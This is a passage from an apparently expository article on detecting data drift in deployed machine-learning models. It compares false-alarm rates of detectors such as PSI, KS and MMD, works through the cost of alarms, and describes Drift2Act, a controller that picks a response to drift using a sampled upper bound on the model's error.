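| Detector | 50 rows a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
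|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Domain classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

*Days with a false alarm out of 30, averaged over five simulations, from Singh.*

The population stability index (PSI), which banks often use, sorts the values of a column into bins and compares the share of reference values p_i in each bin with the share of new values q_i:

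PSI = Σ_i (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i / p_i)

By convention, a PSI above 0.2 triggers an alarm. Even when nothing has changed, the average PSI with ten bins is about 9/n for a batch of n rows. This is 0.18 for 50 rows, almost at the threshold, and 0.045 for 200 rows. A fixed threshold therefore makes sense only for batches above a certain size.

Singh also writes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed counts for the three detectors concerned are identical with and without it. The software probably applied a correction in both versions, because fourteen independent tests at the 5% level would produce a false alarm on about 15 days in 30, while the "uncorrected" KS test produced one on fewer than one day in 30.

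In a second experiment, Singh gradually raised the values in the age column by up to 20 years. The KS test, which examines each column separately, raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift. MMD, which compared whole rows, detected almost nothing. The choice between separate columns and whole rows is thus part of how a table is represented. When whole rows are compared, the unchanged columns dilute a change in a single column, as they did in the experiment by Reddi and colleagues. Singh did not measure whether the change in age harmed a model.

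The general calculation is simple. If a team runs 20 independent tests a day at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

or about 19 days a month. A Bonferroni correction reduces this to about 5% of days, which still means 18 false alarms a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a 30-day month at 5%, the team would have to run each of the 600 tests at a level of about 0.008%, and would then miss many small shifts.

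### What an alarm is worth

Corrections of this kind reduce alarms when nothing has changed. They do little about alarms on real but harmless shifts, which can be far more common. Suppose a harmful shift occurs in 10 of 100 weeks, a harmless shift in 30, and no shift in the other 60. A sensitive detector raises an alarm in 90% of the weeks with either kind of shift. A selective one raises an alarm in 80% of harmful weeks and 15% of harmless ones. Both raise an alarm in 5% of the weeks with no shift.

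| | Sensitive detector | Selective detector |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms in harmful weeks | 9 | 8 |
| Alarms in harmless weeks | 27 | 4.5 |
| Alarms in quiet weeks | 3 | 3 |
| Share of alarms that indicate harm | 23% | 52% |
| Harmful weeks missed | 1 | 2 |

*Invented example, per 100 weeks.*

The selective detector's alarms are more than twice as likely to be right about harm, but it misses twice as many harmful weeks. The sensitive detector causes 22.5 more needless responses and misses one fewer harmful week, so it is the better choice only if missing a harmful week is worse than 22.5 needless responses. A hospital that can check an alarm in an hour may well prefer the sensitive detector, while a bank that retrains its model after every alarm probably would not.

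Published detection rates rarely allow this calculation, because it requires the detection rate on harmless shifts and an estimate of how often such shifts occur. The CALD results do include the rate on harmless shifts. If CALD's average detection rates with TabICL held over these 100 weeks, and 5% of quiet weeks raised false alarms, about 38% of its alarms would indicate harm, compared with about 25% for MMD on features.

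### Choosing a response under a budget

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* addresses the problem of choosing how to respond to drift. Its system, Drift2Act, chooses among seven actions, each with a cost in arbitrary units. Doing nothing costs 0, recalibrating the probabilities 0.2, passing difficult cases to a person 0.3, adapting the model to recent inputs 1, returning to an earlier version 1.5, and retraining 12. Each label costs 0.05.

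The monitor combines the MMD on features, the change in the model's uncertainty and, once labels arrive, the change in how well its confidence matches its accuracy. From these it estimates the probabilities of four states: no drift, a shift in the inputs, a changed relation between inputs and answers, and a shift that affects only a subgroup. These probabilities influence which action the system prefers, but they do not decide whether the model is safe to use. For that, the system requests labels for a random sample of recent inputs and computes an upper limit on the current error rate:

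U = (error rate in the sample) + (margin for chance)

If U is at most 20%, the model stays in use and the system's options are limited to the corrections that need fewer resources. If U is higher, the system passes cases to a person and schedules a rollback or retraining. Random sampling avoids the bias that the 2019 check by Rabanser and colleagues introduces by labeling the most unusual images.

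| Policy | Total cost | Safety violations | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Abstain when uncertain | 9.8 | 14 | 160 |
| Drift2Act without the upper limit | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Adapt all the time | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |

*Results on a stream of tissue images from several hospitals, from Drift-to-Action Controllers.*

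The first row is the usual arrangement, in which a detector raises alarms and the system does nothing further. It detected the shift about as quickly as Drift2Act did (22 steps versus 20), so the difference in safety comes from the response. The upper limit adds 5.9 units to the cost, the price of 118 labels, and removes the remaining seven violations. On a second stream, of photographs, drawings and paintings, Drift2Act had one violation and the alarms-only policy had 63. The ranking by cost depends on the prices the paper assigned, and a fixed schedule would be more attractive to a team that can retrain cheaply.

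Adapting the model after every alarm can also reduce accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of TabPFN designed to cope with drift over time. On shifted data, it was on average 1.4 points less accurate than the ordinary model, and on the harmful shifts it was 2.2 points less accurate.

The upper limit on error also causes unnecessary responses when labels are scarce. For a single check with 100 labels, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 12 percentage points. If a model is wrong on 10 of them, its upper limit is 22%, and the system takes it out of normal use even though its estimated error is half the allowed 20%. With 150 labels, the same error rate would pass. Drift2Act needs a wider margin than a single check does because its limit must hold at every step.

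All of this requires labels that arrive soon. In the experiments they arrived after 50 steps, but a lender who waits one to three years for repayments would be measuring how the model did on applicants from that long ago. Solozobov lists sending more applications to human reviewers as one response for such cases. Reviewers' decisions arrive quickly, but they record a judgment of the borrower rather than whether the borrower repaid.
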